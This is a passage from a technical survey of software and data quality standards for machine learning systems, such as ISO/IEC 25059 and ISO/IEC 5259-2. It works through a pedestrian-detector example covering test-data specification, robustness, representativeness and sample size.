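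Another affected element is the number of redundantly installed components. Two learned models provide little redundancy if they have the same weaknesses, and engineers generally don't know those weaknesses in advance. Suppose two detectors each miss 2.8% of the 25,000 test pedestrians, or 700 people. They will both miss about 20 of the same people if their misses are independent, but all 700 if they fail on the same images, and the component count is two in either case. Kuwajima and colleagues say that redundant installation makes no sense for learned models, which conflicts with their advice elsewhere in the paper to use redundant and diverse architectures. A more defensible position is that redundancy helps only to the extent that the failures differ, which engineers must measure.

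Two of the affected maintainability elements are the number of components that have no impact on others and the expected time for a modification. The expected time is affected because nobody can forecast how many hours of training a change will need. Two more elements count functions for monitoring the system's state and for diagnosing the causes of failures. Kuwajima and colleagues considered these two unmeasurable because no established methods existed for learned models in 2019.

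The two affected elements in quality in use are the number of required contexts of use and the number of additional contexts where the product might be used. For a car, the required contexts make up the operational design domain. Counting them raises the same problem as B in functional correctness, because "city street" can be counted as one context or a hundred.

### From few elements to a small impact

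Kuwajima and colleagues suggest that the share of affected elements may indicate the size of the impact. By this measure, they find the impact highest for product quality and low for data quality and quality in use. If each affected pair counts as one element, the shares are 8.4% for product quality, 2.4% for data quality and 3.3% for quality in use.

This inference is weak, partly because the count gives every element the same weight. One of the 43 usability elements is affected, compared with four of the eight for functional suitability, which covers whether the system does its job. The figure of 8.4% therefore greatly understates how serious the problem is for an emergency-braking system.

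The classification also involves judgement. The preprint gives reasons for the 20 affected pairs but not for the other 1,444. Kuwajima judged differently in another paper from the same year, *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019), which found further problems in the measure elements for product quality and quality in use. Its main example is functional completeness, which depends on the numbers of missing and specified functions, and it also lists effectiveness, which depends on the number of tasks completed. The preprint had marked no element of either as affected. The true count of affected pairs is therefore probably higher than 20, though the two papers don't allow an exact figure.

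The most important limitation is that an analysis of existing elements can find measures that stop working, but not measures that the series lacks. Even if a detector badly needs images of rainy nights, the count would not include a missing measure for them.

### System data and development data

The largest omission, which Kuwajima and colleagues identify, is development data. They interpret data quality in the series as the quality of data held in the system, such as a database of customers' addresses. In a car, this would include the stored map and the camera's calibration values, but not the 100,000 labelled frames, which stay on the developer's servers when the car leaves the factory. Those frames still determine how the detector behaves, and Kuwajima and colleagues conclude that a quality model for learned systems must cover such data.

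This reading still allows ISO/IEC 25012 to be applied to a training set. ISO/IEC (2015) lists data warehouses among the systems to which ISO/IEC 25024 applies, and a carmaker's store of recordings could reasonably count as one. The labelled frames are system data if the system is the data warehouse, but development data if it is the car. The measures provide no way to express how a defect in the warehouse affects the car. This explains how 124 of the 126 data elements can appear unaffected, since an engineer can still count missing tags and duplicate boxes whatever the detector has learned from them.

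Kuwajima and colleagues also distinguish between test data and training data. Test data quality includes the gap between the conditions that engineers specified and the images they collected. Training data quality includes the quality of the labels, which a developer must weigh against the cost of annotation. The distinction is useful but a little too strict, since faulty labels in a test set also distort the measured miss rate.

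### Test data as the requirements specification

Developers usually collect the data first and then split off a test set at random, so they don't know how well it represents what the car will meet in operation. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that developers first specify what the test data must contain, based on the intended environment, agree this with the customer, and only then collect test data to match. In this scheme, the test data serve as the requirements specification and the training data as the main part of the design specification. Engineers design the training data to achieve the required performance on the test data, finding cases the model handles poorly and collecting more examples of them. They also record the model structure, training settings and random seeds so that they can reproduce the training.

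The specification has two parts: a matrix that divides the test data by weather and time of day, and a performance target for each cell. Each target takes the form of a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model assigns each actual class to each predicted class. The paper's illustrative figures are as follows:

| Environment | Share of test data | Pedestrians classified correctly | Vehicles classified correctly |
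|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

Separate targets prevent good results in common conditions from hiding bad ones in rare conditions. If pedestrians are spread across the cells in the same proportions as the data, these targets amount to an overall rate of 88%. A model that classifies 92% of pedestrians correctly on fine days, 88% on fine nights, 86% on rainy days and 76% on rainy nights also reaches 88% overall, but misses both targets for rain.

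The matrix would also have shown the shortage of rainy-night frames in the example dataset, which has only 500 among 100,000 frames. A test set of 10,000 frames would need 1,000 of them. Using all 500 for testing would limit the test set to 5,000 frames at the required proportions and leave no rainy-night frames for training.

Some details need changing before a carmaker could use the scheme. The confusion matrix has only the classes "pedestrian" and "vehicle", so it has no entry for a pedestrian the detector misses. It needs another column for "nothing found". The reason for the different targets is also questionable. Kuwajima and colleagues give priority to pedestrians on fine days and to vehicles on rainy nights, because many are about at those times. Yet they argue earlier that worst-case performance matters more than average performance in a safety-critical system. A lone pedestrian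 on a dark, wet road may be in more danger than one in a daytime crowd, and a lower target for that situation is hard to justify by the number of pedestrians alone.

Percentages also aren't enough to determine the size of a cell. To measure a miss rate of about 8% to within one percentage point either way, engineers need roughly 2,800 independent pedestrians, however rare the conditions are. It would make more sense to set a minimum count for each cell and weight the results by how often the car will meet those conditions.

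Such minimums quickly add up to a very large test set. Kuwajima and colleagues cite BDD100K, a public driving dataset that tags frames by weather, time of day and scene. With the three kinds of weather, two times of day and six scenes that they mention, the matrix has 36 cells. At 2,800 pedestrians per cell, the test set would need about 100,000 pedestrians, four times as many as the example test set contains. They also cite a catalogue of hazards for computer vision with 1,469 entries. They mention a method from earlier research that requires the test set to cover only combinations of a few attributes, instead of every full combination. This keeps the test set to a practical size, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when several conditions coincide, such as rain, darkness and a tunnel exit.

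Conditions also change after release. Kuwajima and colleagues therefore recommend comparing operational data with the test data and either updating the model or at least detecting the difference. A written specification of the test data gives engineers a definite basis for this comparison. Of the three sources of uncertainty, the matrix mainly addresses scope compliance, while the separate targets for rain also address input quality.

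### Repeated trials, argument leaves and rare cases

Kuwajima and colleagues also criticize the existing measures for being deterministic. Each formula yields a single number, without showing how much it would vary across repeated measurements. They propose adding the number of trials and the variance to the measures, and suggest trials with slightly altered inputs.

Suppose engineers test the detector on five versions of the test set, each with slightly different noise and brightness, and obtain miss rates of 2.5%, 2.7%, 2.8%, 2.9% and 3.1%. The mean is 2.8% and the standard deviation is about 0.2 percentage points. Another detector could have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which would be a reason to distrust it. Kuwajima and colleagues also describe a more direct check of robustness, which measures how far one can alter an image before the model's answer becomes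 wrong.

Both methods capture uncertainty only around the images the engineers already have, so neither is a substitute for the environment matrix.

Kuwajima and colleagues propose using structured arguments to measure the specification itself. In goal structuring notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, a general claim branches into more specific claims, and the branches end in leaves that hold the evidence. They would divide the number of leaves that have corresponding sample data by the number that could benefit from such data. If 12 leaves in an argument about pedestrian detection could benefit from sample data and the dataset contains images for 9 of them, coverage is 0.75. Similar ratios would measure how many functions have their preconditions and their detailed behaviour specified with a structured argument.

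Leaf coverage has an advantage over the older data measures because its denominator comes from outside the dataset. A leaf for rainy nights stays in the count even if no images match it. However, one image is enough to cover a leaf, and a danger nobody thought of has no leaf. A team could also raise its score by writing a less detailed argument with fewer leaves.

Kuwajima and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that a list of rare cases is complete. They suggest measuring the search instead, by the effort spent and the number of rare cases found per unit of time. A falling discovery rate would be encouraging, but it could also mean that the team keeps driving the same roads.

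### Kuwajima and Ishikawa's changes to the series

Kuwajima and Ishikawa responded to this criticism by proposing changes to the quality characteristics. Their paper covers only product quality and quality in use, so it mostly leaves out the quality of development data. Ishikawa, of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, had earlier co-run a survey of engineers in which more than 40% said existing approaches to quality assurance did not work for machine learning.

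Three of its proposals deal with the problem of A and B. Engineers should work with application experts to split a large, vaguely defined function into smaller ones by dividing the dataset, for instance by type of pedestrian and weather. They should relate each measure to the right kind of data: training data represent the design, test data the requirements, and operational data the actual use. They should also consider adding indicators of uncertainty, such as bias and variance, to each measure. Anyone reporting "0.95 of functions correct" would then have to state how the task was divided, which data the result comes from and how much it varies. That removes much of the ambiguity in X, although experts must still judge how to divide the task.

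Five other proposals concern characteristics that lacked good measurement techniques. For example, the series measures software complexity by the number of independent paths through the code. A neural network has only one such path, so small and large networks get the same score. Kuwajima and Ishikawa suggest counting parameters, layers or arithmetic operations, and measuring robustness as a form of behavioural complexity. They would also extend data integrity to cover adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to make confident errors. The remaining three proposals concern monitoring, the independence of components and the time needed for retraining.

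The paper also compares the series with the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Based on this comparison, it proposes adding privacy and the risks of unfair bias and lost human autonomy, and widening usability into "collaboratability", which would include controllability and explainability. Unfair bias is directly relevant to perception if a detector misses some groups of pedestrians more often than others. The same division of the dataset that makes functional correctness countable would reveal this difference if the labels record the relevant attributes.

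Later standards contain several similar ideas, though these may not have come from these papers. ISO/IEC 25059 revises functional correctness for AI systems and adds robustness, user controllability and transparency. ISO/IEC 5259-2 (ISO/IEC, 2024) covers quality measures for data used in analytics and machine learning, and became a European standard in 2025 without changes. Measuring data against the leaves of an argument is closer to safety-case practice than to either standard.

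Kuwajima and colleagues also argued that the quality of the whole system matters more to industry than the quality of the model, because no one uses a model on its own. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) cites studies showing that testing is still largely limited to properties of the model, such as its performance, and neglects requirements from the surrounding system, such as throughput and resource consumption. A detector that finds 97.2% of pedestrians but takes half a second per frame could do well in such a test, although a car at 50 km/h would travel nearly seven metres before the planner received the result.

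## ISO/IEC 25059: the system quality model extended to AI

ISO/IEC 25059 extends the product quality model of ISO/IEC 25010 to AI systems. ISO/IEC (2023) published the first edition in June 2023, and the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published the same text as *EN ISO/IEC 25059* (2024). According to the standard's introduction, AI systems need their own model because they can replace human decisions, work from noisy or incomplete data, give probabilistic results and change during operation. ISO/IEC had already concluded in a technical report that the 25000 series did not sufficiently address the unpredictability caused by learning from data. Kuwajima and colleagues' analysis of the older measures supported a similar conclusion.

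### Five added sub-characteristics

The first edition keeps the characteristics of ISO/IEC 25010, adds five sub-characteristics to them and changes the reading of a sixth, functional correctness.

| Added sub-characteristic | Parent characteristic | Meaning | For a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| User controllability | Usability | How well a user can intervene appropriately and in time | The driver can override braking for a ghost pedestrian |
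| Functional adaptability | Functional suitability | How accurately the system can learn from data or its own past actions and use this in later predictions | The system switches to a different model at dusk |
| Robustness | Reliability | How well the system keeps its level of functional correctness under any circumstances | The miss rate stays near 2% when it starts to rain |
| Transparency | Usability | How far the relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system | The carmaker knows that only 500 of the 100,000 frames show rain at night |
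| Intervenability | Security | How well an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm | A remote operator sees that the camera is blind and stops the car |

These definitions changed little between the draft of the first edition, ISO/IEC (2022), and the draft of its successor, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025). The two drafts agree on four of them but differ on robustness, which the earlier draft tied to a level of "performance" and the later one ties to functional correctness.

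Robustness is the addition most relevant to a missed pedestrian. Its definition refers to "any circumstances", which include unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs, external interference and harsh environments. This combines input quality with scope compliance, although a dirty lens and a country with unfamiliar traffic signs require different remedies. No detector is equally correct under all circumstances, so an evaluator can only report how much correctness it loses, and how large the loss appears depends on the scale. The example detector finds 98% of pedestrians in clear frames and 94% in rain. An evaluator could report that it keeps 96% of its correctness or that its misses triple.

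Functional adaptability is unusual because more of it isn't always better. ISO/IEC warned that a system which learns from its own earlier choices can reinforce bad ones, and that continuous learning can produce different results from the same input. If a detector kept learning on the road, its test results would also gradually become invalid, since engineers measured the 2.8% miss rate on an earlier version. Low adaptability may well be desirable in a safety-critical detector. Switching between two fixed models also counts as adaptability, but engineers can test both models and the switch in advance.

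User controllability and intervenability overlap, but only the definition of intervenability mentions preventing harm. According to the 2022 draft, the key to intervenability is that someone can observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. Neither offers much protection when the system misses a pedestrian, because the driver first has to notice that the car isn't braking and may well intervene too late.

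The first edition also adds to the quality-in-use model transparency and the mitigation of societal and ethical risks. This mitigation includes fairness and privacy, which Kuwajima and Ishikawa had also proposed adding.

### Functional correctness with an expected error rate

In the 2022 draft, ISO/IEC kept the general definition of functional correctness, the degree to which a system gives correct results with the needed precision. It added a note that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", because one expects a certain rate of errors with probabilistic methods. According to the web page *ISO 25059*, the published edition contains the same warning, so evaluators must measure both correctness and incorrectness carefully.

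For conventional software, an incorrect function is a defect that the supplier can find and repair before delivery. The supplier can't repair the example detector's 700 missed pedestrians one by one, because retraining may recover some and cause the detector to miss others that the old version found. A requirement for the detector therefore has to specify an error rate and the conditions in which it applies.

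This improves on a model that assumes correct software, but it doesn't settle how many errors are too many. A supplier could cite the note to excuse a poor miss rate. The word "observed" also limits the note to circumstances that someone has tested or recorded, so a snowstorm missing from the test set falls under robustness instead. ISO/IEC also mentioned possible trade-offs between correctness, robustness and performance efficiency. For example, a larger network might find more pedestrians but take longer to process each frame.

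### Safety in ISO/IEC 25010:2023

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 introduced safety as a ninth characteristic. Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 16443* (2024), which reproduces that edition, defines it as a product's capability, under defined conditions, to avoid states that endanger life, health, property or the environment. It has five sub-characteristics, which apply to an emergency-braking system as follows:

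- **Operational constraint** means keeping operation within safe limits when a hazard arises. The system might cap the car's speed in heavy rain.
- **Risk identification** means recognising a course of events that could lead to unacceptable risk, such as a pedestrian's path crossing the car's.
- **Fail safe** means moving to a safe mode after a failure. If the camera breaks, the car slows down and alerts the driver.
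- **Hazard warning** means warning of unacceptable risks early enough for a reaction.
- **Safe integration** means staying safe during and after the addition of a component, such as a new radar.

Most of these depend on the perception component being right. If a pedestrian is missing from the object list, the system identifies no risk and gives no warning. The fail-safe mode doesn't start either, because nothing has broken. High ratings for all three functions in tests with correct object lists are therefore weak evidence of how the car will behave on a wet evening, when perception may miss objects.

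The definition also differs from the one in safety standards. A note explains that other standards define safety as freedom from unacceptable risks, whereas this one describes a capability of the product. A high score for that capability does not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. When it is unclear which behaviour is safer, as with sudden braking in front of a lorry, another note suggests using a hazard analysis and risk assessment to derive safety goals. These are functional safety methods, so the quality model relies on standards such as ISO 26262 for these cases.

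The current edition of ISO/IEC 25059 does not use the safety characteristic because it refers to the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, which had none, and a dated reference excludes later editions. Until the revision appears, a carmaker that wants both this characteristic and the AI additions must combine the two standards itself.

### The draft second edition and ISO/IEC 25058

The draft second edition adds safety and its five sub-characteristics but does not adapt any of them to AI. It also keeps intervenability under security, although preventing harm seems to belong with safety.

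Members voted on the draft between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. ISO lists the voting as closed, while arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* already refers to a final draft, the next stage. CEN gives 18 July 2027 as the publication date, so the 2023 edition is still current.

The other main changes have little to do with perception. The product model gains environmental sustainability under performance efficiency, which makes a detector's energy use a quality concern. A new model for AI services covers traceability to user needs, adaptability of the service and customisation. The alignment with ISO/IEC 25010:2023 is incomplete in places. For example, the draft cites that edition for functional correctness but keeps the 2011 wording, whereas the 2023 definition refers to accurate results for intended users.

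The draft adds selection bias to the vocabulary, defining it as a bias that can occur when samples are collected in a way that does not represent their real-world distribution. This describes the example dataset, with its 500 frames of rain at night, quite well. But the draft does not make selection bias a characteristic in the product model, and the introduction leaves data quality to ISO/IEC 25012 and the ISO/IEC 5259 series.

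According to ISO, a planned standard, ISO/IEC 25058, will contain quality measures and guidance for the models in ISO/IEC 25059. The project had only just entered the work programme when ISO last updated its entry. The standard will replace a 2024 technical specification whose title, as AI Standards Hub's *prEN 18286* lists it, includes "guidance for quality evaluation" but doesn't mention measurement.

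### Qualities attached to entities

ISO/IEC 25059 attaches its qualities to "an AI system" as a whole. Two years earlier, *Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2021), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering and Fujitsu, had proposed a finer division. It assigns each property to a concrete entity, such as the training data or the trained model. Each property has a measure, and each measure has an evaluation rule, usually a threshold.

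They group the entities into five views:

| View | Entities | Examples of properties |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model type, trained model | Correctness in development and at runtime, robustness, stability |
| Data | Development data, runtime data | Representativeness, completeness, independence of training and test sets |
| System | Output supervision, scope supervision, other components | How well supervision detects wrong outputs or a changed context |
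| Infrastructure | Hardware, training and execution algorithms | Suitability, efficiency |
| Environment | Training process, society, scope of use | Energy consumption, social impact, scope compliance |

This division removes some of the ambiguity in "correctness". The example detector's miss rate of 2.8% is its correctness in development, and its miss rate on the road is a separate property that needs its own data. The division also includes scope compliance, with novelty detection as a possible measure. The quality of supervision is a separate property too. Suppose a monitor flags 490 of the detector's 700 misses and raises 1,000 false alarms over the 24,300 pedestrians the detector found. It catches 70% of the misses, with a false alarm rate of about 4%.

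Some of the suggested measures would not work well on images. For representativeness, Siebert and colleagues suggest statistical tests such as the two-sample t-test, which compares averages. A dataset recorded entirely at dusk could have the same average brightness as a mixture of sunny days and dark nights, and would then pass a t-test on brightness.

The paper's use case comes from Fujitsu's accounting centre rather than from driving. A learned classifier sorts purchase requests into three categories, backed by a monitor and a correction engine based on expert rules. An example for such a classifier shows how thresholds can change which model is chosen. One decision tree has an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 95%, and another has 97%. The interpretability targets are at most 20 nodes and a depth of at most 5. Only the first tree meets them, because the second has 300 nodes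 and a depth of 10.

Fujitsu checked the model in three small case studies with six practitioners each. The practitioners already knew and used 77% of 22 properties. Of 34 measures, they used 45%, wanted to use another 28%, and left out 15% because of technical difficulty or cost. In the last study, they judged 83% of six measures to be effective. These results suggest that practitioners recognise the properties, but they are opinions about an office task and don't establish that using the model would uncover a dangerous gap in a detector.

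### A model for the component alone

A supplier of perception software often doesn't build the car, so it cannot test many of the qualities in ISO/IEC 25059. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this its main criticism of the standard. Its example is co-existence, the ability to share an environment and resources with other products without harming them. A detector's developer cannot test this alone, but can test a requirement derived from it, such as a limit on memory use.

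Four team members first collected 163 attributes from three ISO standards and two studies, and merged duplicates into 80 groups. They then judged where engineers could test each group. Their initial agreement was only moderate, at about 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled the differences by discussion. They found 44 groups testable on the component, and 40 of these also reflected requirements from the surrounding system. Further merging left 30 attributes in seven categories:

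| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis | Analysability, monitorability, testability, understandability |
| Confidence | Explainability, functional correctness, interpretability |
| Consistency | Repeatability, reproducibility |
| Continued operation | Deployability, resilience, reliability, resource utilisation, robustness, time behaviour |
| Maintenance and evolution | Domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability |
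| Responsible AI | Compliance, fairness, inclusivity, and consideration of economic, health and safety, and societal and ethical risks |
| Security and privacy | Privacy, resistance |

The criticism seems right for perception, and the narrower scope produces better definitions. For example, robustness means preserving functional correctness under *specified* fault modes or conditions. A carmaker can write "rain up to 10 mm per hour" into a contract and test it, which is impossible with "any circumstances". The health and safety attribute is less suitable because it covers risks to the system's users, who do not include the person in front of the car.

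The evaluation was an invitation-only survey that ran in August and September 2025 and received 22 complete responses. When asked which properties they test or should test, respondents most often named accuracy and other measures of predictive quality. They rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important attributes in the model, and resistance to malicious use as the hardest to test. All 22 agreed that considering quality attributes in testing reveals more problems before production. This is weak evidence for the model itself, because respondents could just as easily have agreed if the model had listed different attributes, and nobody compared the defects that teams found with and without the list. Twelve of the respondents had done no more than read about quality attributes.

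The model also leaves out data quality, which the team plans to cover in a separate model. Several respondents named data among the main difficulties, and one mentioned how representative the test data are.

### Uncertainty, measures and thresholds

Neither ISO/IEC 25059 nor the two research models has a characteristic for uncertainty. Siebert and colleagues come closest. Their list includes properties related to all three sources of data-driven uncertainty, and they recommend estimating the uncertainty of a model's output during operation. But their list has no entry for this estimate, so a team could work through every property without checking how good the estimate is.

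In the Software Engineering Institute's quality model, the "confidence" category covers insight into the machine-learned model and its outputs, but omits calibration, which is how closely a detector's scores match its actual success rate. If a pedestrian detector is well calibrated, about 90% of the boxes it scores at 0.9 contain a pedestrian. Survey respondents mentioned calibration, but considered it more relevant to large language models. Even good calibration doesn't account for pedestrians the detector misses, because they have no box to score.

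Under ISO/IEC 25059, a supplier could report uncertainty as part of transparency, for instance by giving the miss rate on rainy nights with its confidence interval. That would help the engineers who read the report, but not the planning software in the moving car.

An evaluator who needs a numerical score can use the general measures for ISO/IEC 25010, which are also under revision. The draft of ISO/IEC 25023 (ISO/IEC, 2026) adds a measure called functional accuracy, 1 − A/B, where A is the number of test cases that miss a specified threshold and B is the total number of test cases. If an object recogniser gets 10 of 100 images wrong, its functional accuracy is 0.9. Counting test cases avoids the arbitrary division into functions that Kuwajima and colleagues criticised. The example detector scores 0.972 on this measure.

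The formula still gives a single value without an uncertainty interval. With 100 independent images, a score of 0.9 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 0.83 to 0.94. For response times and other efficiency measures, ISO/IEC points out that 30 measurements are much more reliable than 3 with the same spread, but it says nothing similar in its notes on functional accuracy. It does warn in a general remark that every value depends on whether the test cases are adequate and how well they cover exceptional conditions.

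As with the data quality measures, ISO/IEC leaves developers, maintainers or testers to set a threshold, or a buyer and a supplier to agree on one. The draft's rule of thumb is that values above 0.9 generally indicate high accuracy, depending on context. The example detector misses 8% of pedestrians on rainy nights, so its functional accuracy of 0.92 falls in that range. A carmaker would have to derive a stricter limit from its own hazard analysis and write it into the supplier's contract.

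## ISO/IEC 5259-2: the data quality model extended to training and test sets

Deleting all 500 rainy-night frames from the example dataset barely changes its scores under ISO/IEC 25012. ISO/IEC 5259-2, published in November 2024, adds characteristics of the dataset as a whole. One of them is representativeness, under which the missing frames would count as a defect.

### Training and test data as objects of measurement

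ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) builds on ISO/IEC 25012 and its measures in ISO/IEC 25024. Kuwajima and colleagues had criticised the older series for ambiguity, because "data" seemed to mean data held in the finished system. The new standard removes this ambiguity by listing training, validation and test data among the things to measure, along with production data and a model's output.

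ISO/IEC 5259-2 has a clause for each of the fifteen characteristics in ISO/IEC 25012 except confidentiality. Natale (2024), in *Data and Dataset Quality for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reports that it also takes 42 of the 63 measures in ISO/IEC 25024, some unchanged and some adapted for AI.

To apply the standard, a carmaker describes how and where the data can be used, chooses characteristics and measures, and sets acceptance criteria that fit that use. ISO/IEC gives the example of a network that predicts product sales. For a pedestrian detector, the description could refer to the operational design domain.

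ISO/IEC also defines the target population as the population that a project's conclusions are about. For the detector, this could be every frame its camera will record within the operational design domain. Engineers can use the target population as an outside reference to compare a dataset with.

### Nine added characteristics

AISI's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, explains the nine additions in its own words. Applied to driving data, they look like this:

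| Characteristic | Meaning | In a labelled driving dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Someone can review how the data was collected and handled | An assessor can inspect the records of each recording drive |
| Balance | The categories appear in suitable proportions | Night frames are not a small minority |
| Diversity | The data covers a wide range of scenarios and variations | Pedestrians differ in age, clothing and posture |
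| Effectiveness | The data is usable for the task | Distant pedestrians cover enough pixels, and each category has enough samples |
| Identifiability | Whether the data allows someone to identify individuals | Faces and number plates are blurred |
| Relevance | The data fits the intended use | A dataset for motorway driving contains no car parks |
| Representativeness | The data reflects the conditions of use | Rainy nights are as common as on the road |
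| Similarity | Whether too many samples resemble each other | One person crossing a road does not fill hundreds of frames |
| Timeliness | The data arrives in time for its use | New labels are ready before the next training run |

Some of these are easy to confuse. A blurred frame from the right city is relevant but not effective, and a sharp frame from a country where the car will never drive has the opposite problem. A dataset can score high on both diversity and similarity, although they sound like opposites. If it has recordings from 100 very different streets, with 1,000 nearly identical frames from each, its range is wide but most of its frames add little.

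Representativeness and balance can conflict. As AISI points out, real-world data is not always evenly distributed, so a dataset with equal numbers of frames in every condition may not represent the road. AISI also lists "ignoring rare but critical conditions" as a failure of representativeness, but matching real-world proportions alone doesn't ensure that a dataset includes those conditions. If one frame in a million shows a wheelchair on a motorway, a proportional dataset of 100,000 frames will probably contain none.

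### Ratios and distributions

Most of the measures are ratios A/B, as in ISO/IEC 25024. Jung and colleagues list six measures for balance, four for diversity, three for similarity and one for representativeness. The balance measures concern images and bounding boxes, including their brightness and resolution. Software can compute these measures from the data alone, but it can't compute the representativeness ratio that way.

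Two measures listed under other characteristics also describe the make-up of a dataset. The first, value occurrence completeness, is listed under completeness. As Jung and colleagues define it, this is a ratio A/B, where B is the total number of expected occurrences across all values and A is the number of those occurrences the data contains. The second, listed under consistency, compares the distribution of values in a column with a reference distribution. Jung and colleagues compute it as 1 minus the distance between the two distributions, rather than as an A/B ratio, and recommend choosing a default method where the standard doesn't specify one.

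The technical report *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI, also has separate formulas for coverage, redundancy and representation bias.

### The example dataset against a target mix

The following calculation illustrates what a measure of representativeness can do. It is not ISO/IEC's formula for the representativeness ratio. It uses the target shares that Kuwajima and colleagues proposed for test data, and invented miss rates for a detector that is weak on rainy nights:

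| Condition | Share of dataset | Target share | Difference in percentage points | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 62% | 40% | +22 | 2% |
| Fine night | 27.5% | 30% | −2.5 | 4% |
| Rainy day | 10% | 20% | −10 | 5% |
| Rainy night | 0.5% | 10% | −9.5 | 20% |

The total variation distance, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. Here it is ½ × (0.22 + 0.025 + 0.10 + 0.095) = 0.22, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. To match the target without changing the size of the dataset, engineers would have to replace 22,000 fine-day frames, or 22% of the dataset, with frames from the other three conditions.

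Value occurrence completeness gives the same figure if the target mix is the reference. Of the 100,000 expected frames, the dataset supplies 40,000 fine days, 27,500 fine nights, 10,000 rainy days and 500 rainy nights. Completeness is therefore 78,000/100,000 = 0.78, or 1 − 0.22.

The mix also affects the miss rate. The following calculation assumes for simplicity that every condition has the same number of pedestrians per frame. With the dataset's shares as weights, the detector misses 0.62 × 2% + 0.275 × 4% + 0.10 × 5% + 0.005 × 20% = 2.9% of pedestrians. With the target shares, the same detector, with the same miss rate in each condition, misses 0.40 × 2% + 0.30 × 4% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.10 × 20% = 5.0%. A random test set drawn from this dataset would therefore lead engineers to expect little more than half the misses that would occur in the intended use.

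Perfect balance would not bring the dataset much closer to the target. With 25% of the frames in each condition, the distance is 0.20 and the average miss rate is 7.8%. A balanced test set would still let engineers measure the miss rate as precisely in rare conditions as in common ones. They can then weight the four results by the target shares to get an average miss rate of 5.0%. For training, they may want a larger share of rainy nights than occurs on the road, since the detector has the most to learn there. Separate targets for the training and test sets therefore make sense.

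### Choosing the target and the attributes

*Data Quality Assessment* (2024) points out that an assessor must define the reference data before measuring representativeness, but that summary statistics of the attributes often suffice. A carmaker could therefore use weather records and traffic counts to estimate how common different weather and traffic conditions are, without recording every journey.

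Suppose this estimate is wrong, and rainy nights actually make up 3% of driving and rainy days 27%. The detector's expected miss rate falls from 5.0% to just under 4%, but the distance stays at 0.22. Equal shortages of rainy days and rainy nights add equally to the distance, although the detector is four times as likely to miss someone on a rainy night as on a rainy day. A carmaker that accepts any dataset with a distance below a fixed limit could easily overlook the more dangerous shortage.

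The choice of attributes is just as important. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) note that calling a sample representative raises the questions of which population it should match, in which characteristics, and how to measure the match. A dataset can match the target on each attribute separately and still lack a combination of attributes. For example, the target mix has 30% rain and 40% night, and so does a dataset with 30.5% fine days, 39.5% fine nights, 29.5% rainy days and 0.5% rainy nights. Separate checks of weather and time of day would show no difference from the target, but the distance across the four combinations is 0.19.

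The calculation includes only tagged attributes. If engineers added thousands of rainy-night frames from one well-lit shopping street, the distance would fall, but the detector would have learned little about dark country roads. Checking for this requires a tag for street lighting or road type.

Engineers must also decide whether to count frames or pedestrians. Rainy-day frames in the example test set contain more pedestrians than average, so the shares by pedestrian are 56%, 24%, 19.5% and 0.5%. Counting pedestrians instead of frames reduces the distance from 0.22 to 0.16. It is probably better to count pedestrians when estimating a miss rate, and frames when judging how well the dataset covers the roads.

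### Sample size

Even a set of 100 frames can match the target perfectly. The minimum count that each condition also needs comes under effectiveness, not representativeness.

Reweighting makes small samples a bigger problem. The example test set has 125 pedestrians on rainy nights, and a detector that missed 25 of them would have a miss rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 28%. In the dataset's own mix, this uncertainty hardly affects the average, because rainy nights have a weight of only 0.5%. In the target mix their weight is 10%, so this uncertainty alone means the overall rate could be anywhere from 4.4% to 5.8%. Reporting "5.0%" without an interval would hide how little evidence there is for the most dangerous condition.

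Natale describes the approach in ISO/IEC 5259-2 as predominantly deterministic and suggests that later work could add statistical methods. The experiments by Jung and colleagues show why these are needed. In their hospital experiment, value occurrence completeness averaged only 0.839 before anyone had added errors, because the frequencies of values differed between the five parts of the table. Reading this score as a defect rate would mistake random variation for errors in the data.

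### Deciding in the car what to record

Carmakers could reduce such gaps by choosing more carefully what to record. In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) propose that the car select which data to keep as it drives. Test fleets have usually recorded as much as possible and sorted it later, which fills storage with common scenes and delays the search for rare ones.

The paper first selects the quality characteristics that such a system should control. It starts from more than 38 characteristics in existing frameworks and filters them in three steps, keeping those inherent in the data, then those that matter during collection, and finally those that depend on which data the car selects. The last step removes accuracy, for example, because choosing one frame over another doesn't make either more accurate. Relevance, balance, diversity and similarity remain, with definitions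 from ISO/IEC 5259-2.

Representativeness is not among the four. This is a significant omission for a driving system, since a dataset can be varied and balanced without matching the roads where the car will operate. The method could still accommodate it, because engineers specify the desired properties of the dataset as a target. The car then repeats four steps:

1. It keeps a compact estimate of the dataset's current make-up.
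2. It estimates how much a new frame would reduce the gap between this make-up and the target.
3. It records the frame if the value is high enough, and otherwise discards it.
4. It updates the estimate.

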